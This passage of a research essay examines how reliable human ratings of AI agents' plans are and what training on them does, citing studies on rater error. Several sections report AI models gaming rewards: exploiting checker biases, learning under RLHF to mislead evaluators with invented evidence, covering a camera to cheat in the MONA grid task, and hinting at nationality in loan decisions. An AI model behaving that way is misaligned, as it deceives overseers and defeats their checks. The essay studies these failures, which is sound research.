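With so few pairs, the true accuracy of the experts' majority vote could be anywhere from about 35 to 63 per cent. The researchers had also chosen a difficult set, in which both ideas in every pair were good enough to appear in a published paper. A rater who can't choose between two reasonable methods may still spot a hopeless one.

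In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on a similar task. It was right for 77.1 per cent of the pairs of ideas, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. A prediction counted only if the model picked the right idea in both orders, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The best version of their model also scored 67.5 per cent on pairs collected by Wen and colleagues. Written descriptions of ideas therefore contain clues about which idea will do better, whether or not people notice them.

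People did much better in a study of plans that AI agents had written. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collected 248 cases of a senior researcher correcting an agent's plan, drawn from 26 research projects. In one case, a small language model scored zero on a set of programming tests, and the agent proposed switching to a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small one. They later found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text, so the same fault would have affected the larger model.

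Thirteen PhD students and postdocs who had not worked on these projects read the records up to the moment of the correction, with help from an AI assistant, and then chose between the agent's plan and the corrected one. They picked the corrected plan 73.4 per cent of the time, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, did so 63.5 per cent of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Sun and colleagues mostly kept cases on which the models' answers had varied.

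Nobody ran both plans in each case. The answer counted as right was the senior researcher's correction, supported by what happened later in the project, so part of the 73.4 per cent may be researchers agreeing with other researchers. The result still makes sense, because noticing that a plan has skipped an obvious check, with the full record to read, is probably easier than predicting which of two decent methods will score higher on a benchmark.

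### Random and shared error

A panel of raters can perform at chance because its members know too little or because they all believe the same wrong thing, like the raters who missed the baggage fees on the Lisbon flights. If $k$ raters score a plan, the shared and individual errors in their average have a total variance of

$$\sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{individual}}}{k}$$

Adding raters reduces only the effect of mistakes they don't share. If five experts were each right 60 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 68 per cent of the time, but if they all made the same mistakes, it would still be right only 60 per cent of the time.

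The experts whom Wen and colleagues recruited seem to have mostly lacked information. Each expert's answer matched the panel's majority 75.1 per cent of the time. That is not far above the 68.75 per cent expected from five people tossing coins, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. The researchers did find one likely shared error, a tendency to favour mathematically complex ideas that then lost. However, they tested this on pairs chosen because the complex idea had lost, so the test shows that experts used complexity as a clue, but not that the clue is misleading on average.

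Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, describes a much clearer case of shared error. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors, predicted the winners of 50 real tests from screenshots. They were right 48.5 per cent of the time. Their majority vote was right for 24 of the 50 tests, and their confident answers were right 49.3 per cent of the time.

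Yet these practitioners agreed with each other fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.53. The intraclass correlation for a single practitioner was 0.54, and the Spearman–Brown formula turns this into a reliability of about 0.95 for the average of all 15:

$$\frac{15 \times 0.54}{1 + 14 \times 0.54} \approx 0.95$$

Many researchers would call this level of agreement excellent, but the judgments predicted the winners no better than chance. The problem remained when language models replaced the people. Two different models agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.74, but each agreed with the real results at only about 0.2.

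Dooskin works for a company that sells AI predictions of such tests, so it benefits if human experts look bad. Web pages are also not plans, and perhaps nobody can predict from a screenshot how visitors will behave. But the pattern could easily occur with plans, because people in the same field learn the same rules of thumb about what a good plan looks like. He et al. suspect that the clear, logical structure of their assistant's plans made people trust even the flawed ones.

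The errors people share are often optimistic. In *Edustories* (2026), education experts judged how real classroom interventions had turned out. They were right between 57 and 64 per cent of the time, and most of their mistakes came from taking a failure for a short-term success. If people judge agents' plans the same way, they are more likely to approve a bad plan than to reject a good one, and a model trained on their ratings will learn the same optimism.

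Human judgments would be more useful if raters knew when they were likely to be wrong. In *SciPredict* (2026), scientists predicted the results of experiments in their own fields and were right about 20 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the results they had judged least predictable to about 80 per cent on those they had judged most predictable. The A/B testers could not tell when they were likely to be wrong, so a developer should check whether raters' confidence predicts their accuracy before relying on it.

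### Good plans that look wrong

Raters can also make the same mistake and underrate a good plan, as professional commentators did with AlphaGo's Move 37. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the stone proved decisive about a hundred moves later.

An agent still shouldn't be free to try whatever its overseers dislike, because most moves that look like blunders to a professional are blunders. Suppose that one in 50 strange-looking plans is brilliant and that each of the other 49 wastes £100. Trying all 50 pays off only if the brilliant one saves more than £4,900. A plan might save that much in drug research, but not in booking a weekend trip.

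People usually don't carry out plans they have rejected, so they can discover that they approved a bad plan, but it is hard to know how often they reject good ones. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas regardless of their ratings. Sun and colleagues could not avoid it, because an agent's original plan usually ended when the senior researcher stepped in.

### Is success a fair test?

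A sensible plan can fail through bad luck or bad execution, and a poor one can succeed. The table shows the results for the 63 participants in He and colleagues' study who could neither edit the plans nor step in later.

| Task | Plan quality | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
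| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

In one study, He and colleagues asked people whether executing an AI assistant's plan could give a correct outcome, then scored their answers against the quality of the plan. The plan for a credit card bill was flawed but worked 78 per cent of the time, yet they counted anyone who trusted it as "miscalibrated". The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request.

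People were too trusting by either standard. In this group, they answered yes 87 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of the results were correct.

Whether a plan succeeds can be a very weak test of whether someone can tell good plans from mediocre ones. Across all the groups, plans that scored 5 led to a correct result 66.7 per cent of the time, and plans that scored 3 or 4 did so 59 per cent of the time. If there were equally many of each kind, a rater who could always tell them apart, and who predicted success for the better kind and failure for the other, would be right only about 54 per cent of the time.

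Running each plan many times would give a fairer test, because researchers could then compare the raters' scores with each plan's success rate. This is often practical in a simulation. When a plan can run only once, raters can instead estimate the probability that it will work. If they give each of a set of plans an 80 per cent chance and about 80 per cent of those plans work, their probabilities are accurate at that level, and blaming them for one of the failures would be outcome bias. A yes-or-no question doesn't record these probabilities, since a "yes" could mean 55 per cent or 95 per cent.

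A plan's success is also the wrong standard for judging a rating about permission. If a rater gave the Lisbon plan a 2 because the user had never agreed to nonrefundable tickets, that rating would still be right even if the weekend went well.

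## What happens when a model is trained on these ratings?

Most methods for training an agent on plan ratings compare several plans for the same task and make the agent more likely to write plans like the better ones, so the developer rarely needs to know exactly how good a plan is. Comparing plans removes some errors in the ratings but not others.

### What cancels in a comparison

As in generalizability theory, the task's difficulty and the rater's severity cancel out when one rater scores two plans, A and B, for the same task. Subtracting one score from the other leaves

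$$X_A - X_B = (\nu_A - \nu_B) + (\nu_{Ar} - \nu_{Br})$$

Here $\nu_A$ is how good plan A seems to raters in general, and $\nu_{Ar}$ is rater $r$'s own reaction to it, including any carelessness. If plan A buys nonrefundable tickets and rater $r$ hates those, the rater may prefer plan B even though most raters find plan A better, and subtraction won't remove that reaction.

Comparisons therefore help most when raters differ mainly in how harshly they score. They would probably have helped little with the Norwegian grant reviewers, who mostly disagreed about particular proposals.

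A reward model usually learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers plan A as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ is the reward model's score for plan A. As Xu, Ye and colleagues set out in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), only the difference between the two scores enters the training, so adding ten points to both would change nothing. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning, makes a similar subtraction. The model writes several answers to one problem, and the training signal for each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

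A rater's severity cancels out only if the same rater scores all the plans being compared. Even then, a very lenient rater who can only answer yes or no may approve every plan. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic reward signals, that a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. The lenient rater's scores do no harm in that case, but the effort of rating is wasted.

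### Choosing the best of several plans

The simplest way to use the ratings is to have the agent write $n$ plans for a task and keep the highest-rated one. How much better is that plan than an average one?

Measure both the quality of a plan and its rating in standard deviations from the average for the task. If the raters' errors are independent of each other and of quality, the correlation between rating and quality is $\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the reliability of the rating. If both also follow a normal distribution, a plan whose rating is $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected quality of $\sqrt{\rho}\,z$. The highest of $n$ ratings has an expected value of $m_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The average gain in quality is therefore

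$$\text{gain} = \sqrt{\rho} \times m_n$$

For 16 plans, $m_n$ is 1.77. A reliability of 0.3 gives a gain of 0.97 standard deviations, and a reliability of 0.8 gives 1.58.

| Plans to choose from | Gain with perfect ratings | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 1.78 |

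Unreliable ratings reduce the gain from choosing the highest-rated plan, but the gain falls proportionally less than reliability itself because it depends on the square root of reliability. Choosing from more plans can also make up for noise. Choosing from 1,000 plans using ratings with a reliability of 0.3 does about as well as choosing from 16 using perfect ratings.

A reward model can score 1,000 plans for a weekend in Lisbon in moments, far faster than a person could read them. It can also be more reliable than the people whose ratings it was trained on. The model can't detect from a plan's text that a certain rater was tired that afternoon, so with enough data, errors of this kind mostly average out. The model still learns whatever the raters have in common, which can include their mistakes.

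### When the raters share an error

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that true quality has a variance of 1, an error shared by all raters has a variance of 0.5, and each rater's own noise has a variance of 2. The shared error might come from advertised fares that leave out baggage fees.

With one rater, the total variance is 3.5. The part that would recur with another rater is 1.5, so the apparent reliability is 1.5/3.5, or 0.43. Averaging ten raters cuts the noise from 2 to 0.2:

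$$\text{apparent reliability} = \frac{1 + 0.5}{1 + 0.5 + 0.2} = 0.88 \qquad \text{share from true quality} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5 + 0.2} = 0.59$$

Even with a high reliability of 0.88, true quality accounts for only 59 per cent of the variance. Choosing the highest-rated plan raises both quality and shared error, each in proportion to its variance. The last two columns show the average increase in each when the developer picks the highest-rated of 16 plans.

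| Raters per plan | Apparent reliability | Share from true quality | Gain in quality | Rise in shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 1.35 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.44 | 0.72 |

The extra raters are worth having because they raise the gain in quality from 0.94 to 1.35. But a developer who checks the winning plan with ten new raters will overestimate its quality. The new raters will score it about 2.03 above the average plan, and a third of that is error they share with the original raters. In the Lisbon example, the cheapest-looking plan out of 16 is more likely than a typical plan to involve an airline with hidden fees, and the new raters will overlook the fees too.

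Even so, the plans do get better in this example. Quality rises twice as much as the error, however many plans the developer compares.

### Why long training can do worse

Training on ratings changes the plans an agent writes, whereas picking the highest-rated of 16 plans only selects among those it already writes. Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a reassuring phrase that raises its rating by several points without making the plan better. Fewer than 2 per cent of sets of 16 plans will include one with the phrase. But if each round of training doubles the odds that the agent uses the phrase, about half of its plans will contain it after ten rounds.

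The calculation also assumes that quality can keep rising as easily as error. A plan for a simple errand can probably always be made to sound a little more convincing, even after it is good enough to complete the errand and can't get any better. Once most plans work, error accounts for more of the remaining differences in their ratings. If the variance of true quality falls from 1 to 0.25 while the variance of the shared error stays at 0.5, further selection raises the error twice as much as the quality.

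In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how different errors affect training. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an automatic checker with deliberate faults. With an accurate checker, the trained model got 85.6 per cent of the sums right, according to Gupta and Joshi's review.

| Fault in the checker | What happened |
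|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, but a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a certain format | Slower learning while the model abandons the format |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy ends at 0.6% |

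Rewarding the word "Certainly" did limited damage because the model could open with it and then do the sum properly. The reward for "python" made correct answers less likely because it taught the model to write computer code it could not run and then give an arbitrary number as the result.

This kind of collapse can happen even when the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start of training, and so would have looked nearly perfect if tested on the untrained model's answers. The overall error rate can also be misleading. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer made accuracy level off, while one that accepted them on only one side made fewer mistakes but could make accuracy collapse.

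The experiments on presentation found that arguments, tone and length affect how people rate plans. A model could learn to use these if it happens to try them, but it may not find every weakness in the ratings. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in automatic judges. Models in training exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. In another study, researchers trained a model against a process reward model, which scores the separate steps of an argument. When they rephrased the trained model's answers, 43 per cent of its gain in reward disappeared, so much of what it had learned was how to word its answers.

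### Models that learn to convince people

The best-known evidence that training can teach a model to fool human raters comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, with up to three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

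| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong work approved, before | Wrong work approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the models supported their wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

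The programming reward imitated human ratings rather than using them directly. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with a person's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

The correlation between a person's verdict and actual correctness was only 0.49, lower than the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. These figures can be used to estimate the error people share. Squaring 0.49 gives 0.24, the share of variance in one person's verdicts that tracks correctness. If each person's own noise is independent, 0.63 of the variance is common to both people. The difference, 0.39, is shared error, which is larger than the share that tracks correctness. This estimate is rough because correctness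 is yes-or-no and the verdicts were also coarse. Some of the shared error may also come from the training, if the correlations include programs by the trained model.

A later attempt to reproduce part of the study casts doubt on the results for question answering. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from the text. The reward model never saw the passages. When a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to sound right.

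Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages and made some other changes, including switching to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were also cut off, but nobody has shown that this explains the result there.

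Wen and colleagues defended withholding the passage from the reward model as realistic, since people often have limited information when they judge a model's work. The original paper never mentions the omission, and its results on questions are now weak evidence about ordinary training. The defence is stronger for plans, because someone who rates the Lisbon plan from its text alone can't see the baggage fees, just as the reward model couldn't see the passage. The corrected experiment suggests that training rewards persuasion much less when the judge can check the facts.

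The critique accepts that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and says this has already happened in commercial products trained on users' reactions. Users who approve their own agents' plans are in a similar position, so a company that trains on their approvals should probably worry more than one that pays people to check plans carefully.

### Noisy approval in MONA

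MONA makes training depend heavily on ratings, because an overseer's approval replaces later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera to test how accurate this approval has to be. The agent should push one block into the hole for one point, after which the camera ends the game. It can cheat by covering the camera with a block, then pushing both blocks into the hole for two points.

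The researchers calculated the approval from how useful each action would be to an agent that did the task properly. With exact approval, an agent that optimised only one step ahead did the task as intended. They then added increasing amounts of noise. The noisier the approval, the further ahead the agent had to plan to do the task well, and agents that planned further ahead were more likely to cover the camera. Even with a lot of noise, there was still a planning horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating.

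This is encouraging, but the researchers could find that horizon because they could see the cheating. A developer who uses MONA because cheating is hard to detect would have to choose the horizon some other way. The added noise also had no connection to what makes a plan look good to a person, so the experiment provides little evidence about shared errors.

Approval was imperfect in the programming experiment too. The approver scored whether the agent's tests were valid and correct but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. The MONA agent's programs still did better on hidden tests than those of the ordinarily trained agent.

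The loan experiment is less informative about how good approval must be. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the ordinarily trained agent for mentioning an applicant's nationality instead of penalising it. The agent still kept nationality out of the text and hinted at it indirectly, as before, so this reward evidently had very little effect on its behaviour.

The same experiment shows that the source of the approval matters, since the hinting returned under MONA once approval depended on how a frozen model decided each case. Farquhar and colleagues warn that outcomes can also affect approval less directly. If the overseer used a prediction market to forecast how well an application would turn out, traders might notice the hidden hint and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the rewrite without knowing why it would succeed. Plan ratings could have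 a similar problem if raters learn which styles of plan have scored well and begin to predict the score instead of judging the plan.

Heath replaced the exact approval in the camera task with approval from models trained on examples. One model estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it would lead to cheating, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval.

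| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released, so they do not independently confirm its results. The agent in the last row was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's results come from a single run of each setup. Cheating takes some skill, because the agent has to cover the camera and then push in both blocks. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that mostly fails at the simpler task may avoid cheating only because it lacks the skill to cheat. With longer training, the agent could have learned either to behave well or to cheat.

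### Are noisy ratings good enough?

Most studies of noise in training report the share of labels that are wrong, so it helps to convert reliability into that form. Suppose a rater compares two randomly chosen plans for the same task. Under the same assumptions as before, with no shared error, the rater prefers the better plan with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}}{\pi}$$

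A reliability of 0.8 means that about 15 per cent of comparisons between plans are wrong. If a single rating of a plan is about as reliable as a grant review, at 0.2 to 0.4, then 28 to 35 per cent of comparisons will be wrong. These mistakes mostly involve plans of similar quality, where a wrong choice matters less. Experimenters who flip labels at random also reverse the easy comparisons, so their results may exaggerate how much these mistakes harm the trained model.

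Some of the evidence makes even a third of labels being wrong look tolerable. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model learned mathematics while the researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions. Its accuracy rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent without any reversals. A common explanation uses the quantity

$$J = 1 - \text{share of bad answers accepted} - \text{share of good answers rejected}$$

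When $J$ is positive, good answers earn more reward on average than bad ones, so the model learns, but more slowly. When $J$ is zero it learns nothing, and when $J$ is negative it gets worse. Reversing 40 per cent of rewards leaves $J$ at 0.2. In the study of errands, people trusted sound and flawed plans about equally often, which puts $J$ near zero. But those plans were for different tasks, so it isn't clear how well the same people would have compared two plans for one task.

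The theory doesn't always hold. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different family, collapsed when only 30 per cent of the rewards were wrong, although $J$ was still 0.4. When the amount of training is fixed, random errors can also lower the final accuracy as well as slow learning. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Completely random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, but they did little for models from other families or made them worse. Qwen models' tolerance of noise is therefore weak evidence about models in general.

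In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reject the claim that models can learn nearly as well from wrong answers. They re-examined a dataset in which every answer was supposed to be wrong and found that about 16 per cent were right. After they removed the right answers, a model trained on the rest scored 9 points lower on a standard test than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format.

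The wrong answers in that dataset came from the same language model that the researchers were training, so the labels rewarded mistakes that the model already tended to make. A shared error among raters similarly rewards plans that look good to everyone. Replacing the answers with random numbers was even more damaging and pushed accuracy below where it had started, because random errors do little harm only while enough of the labels are right.

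Zhu and Kang also studied real human mistakes, which are closer to the errors in plan ratings. They corrected 600 examples in which people had translated questions into database queries, and found errors in 62 per cent. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. That loss is significant, though perhaps small given that most of the examples contained an error.

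The amount of noise in human preference labels is uncertain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6 per cent of the labels are noisy in one public dataset, 39 per cent in another and 48 per cent in a third. Some of this noise may be reasonable disagreement about which response is better. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people's preferences between recordings of a simulated robot hand contradicted the task's true reward 55 per cent of the time in one dataset and 60 per cent in another, which makes them less accurate than random labels if that reward measures what the developer wants.

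The effect on training also varies. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) made half of a reward model's training labels arbitrary, and its average accuracy on a benchmark fell only from 84.3 to 75.7 per cent. About half of the arbitrary labels would still have been right by chance, so perhaps a quarter of all the labels were wrong. Accuracy fell less on safety than on reasoning, which may be closer to judging plans. But a modest loss of accuracy in a reward model can lead to a larger loss in the model trained with it. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that 10 per cent more reversed preferences can cut the trained model's win rate (how often its responses beat a competitor's) by 30 per cent.

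Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of error matters more than how often it happens. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. This seems the best reading of the evidence and resolves much of the disagreement. A developer using plan ratings can therefore tolerate a fair amount of carelessness and personal taste, but should worry much more about a weakness that most raters share, even if it rarely shows at first. However, almost all the evidence comes from automatic checkers and mathematics, and the review found no studies that trained agents on long tasks.

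Better training methods can correct for some kinds of noise. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) modifies DPO, a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO gets steadily worse as the share of reversed labels grows. The modified version gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. If a label strongly contradicts the model's predictions, the method lowers that comparison's weight and may eventually treat the label as reversed. The trained model's win rate did not fall as the share of reversed labels rose from 10 to 30 per cent.

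Such repairs have limits. Luo and colleagues show that a single label contains too little information to settle a close comparison. Suppose that 75 per cent of people would prefer plan A, and that a label is as likely to be reversed as not. Even someone who knew the 75 per cent figure would be wrong a quarter of the time about whether the label was reversed. Repairs can also fail when errors depend on the content being judged. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated raters who made such errors. In most of these settings, a leading method for handling noise did worse than a method that did not correct for it.

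When most raters make the same error, such a repair can change the careful raters' correct answers, just as a filter that removes inconsistent raters can remove the careful ones. If most people overlook the baggage fees, the model learns to overlook them too, and the repair may reverse the answer of the one rater who looked them up.

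## How should plan ratings be collected?

A developer can't tell from ordinary rating data whether raters' errors are random or shared. Finding out requires a study designed to distinguish the two.

### A study that could separate the sources

Suppose eight agents each write two plans for each of 24 tasks, which makes 384 plans. The raters are 16 people of the kind who will rate plans in practice. All 16 rate the 128 plans for eight of the tasks. Each of the other 16 tasks goes to two raters, who both score every plan for it.

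The researchers use eight framings, which vary whether the agent's explanation appears, whether the plan is a numbered list or a paragraph, and whether the page names the agent. Each rater sees all the plans for a task in one framing and changes framing for the next task. On the eight common tasks, two raters share each framing. A month later, every rater scores 40 of the plans again, 20 in the original framing and 20 in a new one. The researchers also pick ten plans at random from each common task, regardless of rating, and run each several times in a simulation.

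The data scientists who judged plans for Google's health assistant took four minutes per plan. At that pace, each rater would work for about 13 hours.

| Feature of the study | What it makes possible to estimate |
|---|---|
| Several agents on the same tasks | Differences between agents, apart from the difficulty of tasks |
| Two plans per agent for each task | An agent's lasting strength at a task, apart from luck on one attempt |
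| Every rater on the common tasks | Harshness, and raters' differing reactions to particular plans |
| Repeats in the original framing | Momentary error, and drift over the month |
| Several framings for each plan | How far a framing favours some plans over others |
| Plans carried out at random | How much of what raters agree on is shared error |

An invented example shows how the separation works. Suppose that ratings of plans for the same task have a total variance of 1.00, after removing differences in raters' harshness. Of this, 0.30 comes from the plans, 0.20 from raters' lasting reactions to particular plans (plan by rater), 0.15 from framings that favour particular plans (plan by framing), and 0.35 is residual, which here is all momentary error. The correlation between two ratings of a plan is then the sum of the components that both ratings share:

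| | Same framing | Different framings |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater, a month apart | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Two different raters | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The researchers would use these four observed correlations to estimate the variances. The drop from 0.45 to 0.30 gives the plan-by-framing variance, and the drop from 0.50 to 0.30 gives the plan-by-rater variance. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the general point that a study's design determines which effects its data can distinguish, however good the statistical model is.

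The 0.30 still includes errors that all the raters share, so some of the plans have to be run. If the average over many raters and framings correlated at 0.6 with the plans' success rates, about 0.11 of the 0.30 would track success (0.6² × 0.30) and 0.19 would not. Some of that 0.19 could be legitimate, since raters may rightly mark down a plan that succeeds by doing something without permission. The estimate would also be rough, because with 80 plans an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.43 to 0.73.

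### More raters or more framings?

The same invented components can go into a decision study. If each rater scores each plan once, and all the plans for a task go to the same raters in the same framings, the reliability for comparing those plans is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + \dfrac{0.20}{n_r} + \dfrac{0.15}{n_f} + \dfrac{0.35}{n_r}}$$

where $n_r$ is the number of raters and $n_f$ the number of framings, with the raters spread evenly over the framings.

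| Raters | Framings | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.84 |

Five raters who each see a different framing produce more reliable ratings than twenty who all see the same one, at a quarter of the cost. With a single framing, reliability would reach only 0.67 even with an unlimited number of raters.

A team that never varied the framing would not find this out. Its analysis would count the 0.15 as a difference between plans, and twenty raters would appear to have a reliability of

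$$\frac{0.30 + 0.15}{0.30 + 0.15 + \dfrac{0.20}{20} + \dfrac{0.35}{20}} = 0.94$$

In a milder example with real data, the dependability of Huebner and colleagues' school-writing scores rises from 0.89 to 0.95 if they assume that their eight rating scales are the only ones that matter. A company might likewise argue that its product always shows plans in one format, so other formats are irrelevant. But this only makes the ratings repeatable. If the format makes plans with long explanations look better than they are, raters will consistently overrate those plans.

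### Do the usual remedies work?

The effect of rater training has ranged from large to none. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly chose which of 75 public-health professors would watch an 11-minute video about the NIH's nine-point scale for grant proposals. All the professors then scored four one-line descriptions, such as a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness, for which the right score is 5. Those who had watched the video chose the right score 74 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for the others, and agreed more with each other (an intraclass correlation of 0.89, against 0.61). Experienced reviewers needed the video as much as novices did.

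However, the professors in this experiment read descriptions copied word for word from the scoring guide, not proposals. They had to know what a 5 means but did not have to notice a weakness. A similar video might teach people what a 3 means for a plan, but they could still miss that the Lisbon plan buys the tickets too early.

Evidence from real assessments on whether training raters helps is mixed. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) reviewed 14 studies of training for doctors who assess trainees. Ten found no effect, but many were too small to detect one. The only study the reviewers rated as high quality found that a four-day workshop improved agreement for at least eight months. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, a small study of teaching, reports that the intraclass correlation rose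 from 0.04 to 0.64 after training. For workplace appraisals, *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* cites a meta-analysis in which training people to observe behaviour closely improved their accuracy, with an effect size of 0.77.

Even long training may not make raters agree. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), linguistics trainees practised labelling evaluative language for a semester, with homework and group discussion, but they still agreed too little for their labels to be used to train a classifier. They were all working in a second language, which may have contributed.

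Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same detailed rubric and spent 90 minutes calibrating their scores beforehand. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight criteria.

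The psychiatrists agreed least about whether replies made the AI's limits clear. One gave 92 per cent of the replies a 2, and explained afterwards that a reply had to say outright that it came from an AI to score high. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one rater scoring high when others scored low. But a constant difference in harshness is enough to make alpha negative, and these two psychiatrists' average scores differed by 1.7 points.

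Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists have incompatible clinical philosophies, which better measurement can't reconcile. That may be true of how to respond to someone who is suicidal, but a rubric could have settled much of the dispute about limits by asking separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI. The psychiatrists would then have agreed on the answer while still disagreeing about how much that disclosure matters.

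Splitting a verdict into criteria does not always make ratings more reliable. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters agreed more about students' overall performance than about the separate criteria. Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and 5 of 31 in economics. An overall score can be more reliable than its parts because errors on different criteria partly cancel out.

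Disagreement also varies with the kind of criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) reports disagreement on 27.9 per cent of judgments that called for critical analysis and 21.5 per cent of those about whether an answer mentioned something. Adding up the criteria can introduce further errors. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that splitting a rubric did not consistently bring automatic scores closer to human ones, possibly because counting yeses gives a trivial criterion the same weight as a vital one.

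A bad rubric may be worse than none. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators who used rubrics written by a language model to choose between pairs of answers were right only 61 per cent of the time. A model doing the same task was right 83 per cent of the time with human-written rubrics but 54 per cent with model-written ones, which is close to guessing. Anything a rubric omits can affect every rating made with it, so it is worth testing the rubric on plans whose results are already known.

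Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but this advice has had little direct testing with human raters. Smaller steps would have helped with the currency plan that put two transactions in one step, but not with the Lisbon plan, where buying the cheapest tickets looks fine until the rater sees that the hotel search comes next. Small steps also give raters more chances to make a mistake. If a rater wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good steps, a plan with ten good steps will have none rejected only about 60 per cent of the time. Raters should probably score each step with the whole plan in view.

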